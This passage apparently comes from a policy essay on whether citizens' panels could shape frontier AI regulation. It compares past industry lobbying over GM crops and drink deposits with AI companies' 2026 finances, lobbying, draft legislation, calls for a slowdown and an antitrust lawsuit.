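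A jury partly corrects this imbalance by giving a few residents the time and information to study the question. But the companies can then lobby whoever makes the final decision. In New South Wales a minister commissioned the review, but the premier could stop the law. A commerce department that convened a panel on AI could likewise find that the president's office had already decided the matter.

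Leaving the hearing also gave the companies an advantage, because their opponents could no longer present either. The organisers did not want the jurors to hear only one side, so they stopped the remaining interest groups from presenting. Officials and academics spoke instead, and White answered questions on behalf of both sides. This frustrated jurors who had wanted to question the groups directly. If an AI developer withdrew from a panel, the members would also lose access to much of the evidence about its models.

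The companies might have done better to stay, since written arguments alone had reduced poll respondents' support for deposits by 12 points. But attending was risky too, as Monsanto's hostile reception in Canberra two years earlier had shown. Hendriks's *When the forum meets interest politics* compares four cases and finds that interest groups' responses ranged from cooperation to disruptive withdrawal, so an industry won't necessarily oppose a panel.

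### Comparing the money at stake

Monsanto and Anthropic are roughly comparable because both sold shares to the public while governments were arguing about their technology. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sale was the largest ever. The offer price made the company worth nearly as much as Tesla or Meta, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

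| | Monsanto, 2000 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.5 billion in the year | $33.2 billion in nine months |
| Money raised from the share sale | $0.7 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Value at the offer price | About $5 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

After inflation, Anthropic raised about 60 times as much as Monsanto and was valued about 150 times as highly at its offer price. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened 34% above that price on the first day of trading. The gain was about $500 billion, roughly 100 times Monsanto's value in 2000.

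Nanotechnology had no company of comparable importance when the British panels met. The market research firm Lux Research estimated that governments, companies and investors worldwide spent $9.6 billion on nanotechnology research and development in 2005. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than the 2005 total even after adjusting for inflation.

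Anthropic's valuation also depends more on future growth than Monsanto's did. Investors valued Monsanto at about one year's sales and Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. A rule that delayed new models would threaten that growth. If licensing cut Anthropic's value by 1%, its owners would lose $15 billion, so lobbying that made the law one percentage point less likely would be worth $150 million to them. The same calculation for Monsanto gives about $500,000.

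Anthropic's spending commitments also make delay expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's November filing disclosed about $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within a year, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic could avoid paying some of the total, because about $213.8 billion comes with termination rights or conditions that its partners have yet to meet. A pause in training would not cancel the rest, although Anthropic could use spare computers to serve customers.

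Additional money may help an industry much less once it can afford good lobbyists and get meetings with ministers, so these figures do not show that AI companies will have 150 times as much influence as Monsanto had. Even a dispute over deposits of a few cents led the drinks industry to lobby a premier.

Selling shares also forces a company to disclose risks to investors. Anthropic warned in its filing that its models might soon make AI progress twice as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024, though it had not concluded that any existing model did this. A panel could question the company about such a warning, which it has legal reasons to word carefully.

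### Lobbying and Anthropic's draft bill

The companies spent little on direct lobbying at first. In federal disclosures for 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Political donations have since been much larger. In August 2025, backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. Unlike the drinks companies, AI developers and their investors are funding both sides of the argument.

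Companies also try to change the wording of laws. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, a report for *Time*, Perrigo (2023) describes a paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in 2022, urging them not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk. The text the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not treat them that way, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for this result.

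In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They had three main grounds for criticism:

- Outside evaluators would not need a licence.
- The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
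- The bill would override some state laws.

Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

The second point shows how a company could accept a panel's proposal and still weaken it. If citizens asked for a government power to stop dangerous models, a researcher comparing their request with Anthropic's bill would find a match. But officials might be unable to use that power against a model they thought had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe next year, because the risk might not count as imminent. A panel can reduce this problem by saying how strong the evidence must be and by meeting again to review the draft law.

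### Decisions that companies make themselves

In Europe, a company needed official approval to sell or grow a GM crop, so a panel could advise the officials who decided. AI developers decide for themselves when to train a model, whether to use it internally and, in most places, when to release it. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 and Anthropic postponed a training run. No government ordered either decision, and none could easily have consulted a panel beforehand.

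A panel could advise the companies directly, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. The Texas utilities didn't face this problem, because they were monopolies.

Persuading one company is therefore most useful when the measure costs little or customers want it. For expensive measures, a panel needs a law that covers all the main developers. The companies could still influence that law, because the officials who draft it will need their technical knowledge.

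### Competition between states

Countries had an economic interest in GM crops too. A European government that refused a crop risked a trade dispute and some lost business, but it did not expect the refusal to weaken its armed forces.

Governments see AI as important to military power as well as trade. The White House called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record). They wanted to bar these models from federal contract work and build up American alternatives. A panel that recommended a pause would have to explain to such legislators why China would not overtake the United States.

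This objection applies to some safety measures more than others. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection hardly slow a developer down, licensing might, and a pause is meant to. A panel can also attach conditions to its advice, as most lay panels have. For example, it could support a pause only if China accepts one and inspectors can verify it.

Governments are also seeking agreements. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human control of AI. A panel's support could help a government defend such an agreement at home, but it cannot make another government sign. A country without a frontier developer has less to lose from strict rules, but also less power to enforce them on the companies that develop frontier AI.

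### Why people cannot simply refuse a model

Shoppers could refuse GM food once they could identify it, and European supermarkets removed GM ingredients without waiting for a law. An AI model is harder to refuse. The House chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using Chinese models. Someone who books a room or orders a meal does not choose the model behind the service and may not know there is one. An employee may have to use whatever model the employer has bought.

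Refusing to use AI would not protect people from the most severe risks either. Shoppers can avoid the risks of eating GM food by not buying it, but a person who avoids chatbots could still die in an epidemic that someone else planned with one. A label could tell customers which model a service uses, but switching services would not protect them from this danger.

Large buyers have more power. A bank, hospital group or government department could refuse to buy a model until independent evaluators had tested it. A developer might then change its plans to keep its customers, as Novo Nordisk may have done after the 1992 panel. But buyers are more likely to insist on reliability and privacy, which affect their own business, than on preventing a catastrophe that would mostly harm others.

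### Companies that ask for rules

The strongest reason to expect a different outcome for frontier AI than in New South Wales is that some AI companies want regulation, whereas no drinks company is on record as asking New South Wales for compulsory deposits. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. In July, employees of AI companies had asked the US government to back tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

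Landemore and Tang point out that companies may want to slow down but fear that their rivals won't. A law that makes every company wait would remove most of that fear, and a panel's support could help get the law passed.

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to serve themselves. The accusation is reasonable, because large developers can afford audits and lawyers that a new competitor cannot, but a self-serving rule may still protect the public. A panel could ask which parts of a plan would cost the company proposing it more than its rivals, and whether smaller developers could meet the same standard more cheaply. It could also compare a company's essays with the bills it circulates. For example, Amodei's November plan includes a government power to block risky training, while the October draft bill would have made it hard to block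 even a finished model.

The small number of leading developers also makes regulation easier. Inspectors can visit a few companies much more easily than thousands of farms or laboratories, and legislators can set a revenue threshold that exempts everyone else. But a few companies can also coordinate their lobbying more easily, and American rules would not bind foreign developers whose models anyone can download.

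A government may also want a panel because the industry is powerful. A minister who already favours licensing could use citizens' support against company lobbyists, much as the staff of the Brussels mobility minister used a panel to reassure hesitant parties. Vrydagh and Caluwaerts would call this continuing influence, but it could still decide a close vote. It would work only if the minister's colleagues had not already promised the industry to oppose licensing.

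### The antitrust lawsuit

In the energy cases, sponsors that had committed themselves beforehand responded more fully. AI companies face a legal risk if they make such a commitment together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown.

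US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, but it generally lets each company decide on its own to supply less. The subscribers therefore need to show an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. A joint promise to obey a panel would be riskier. If four developers signed a contract to stop training whenever a citizens' assembly told them to, they would have agreed in writing to limit their output, even if they did so for safety.

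Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the contributing antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition is understandable, because an exemption broad enough to cover a slowdown could also protect companies that wanted to keep prices high.

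Each company could still promise alone to follow a panel's advice, but it would risk losing business to competitors that did not. Companies may also jointly ask Congress for a law, since American courts generally protect lobbying, even for laws that would restrict competition. A panel that wants all the leading developers to slow down should therefore address its recommendation to Congress.
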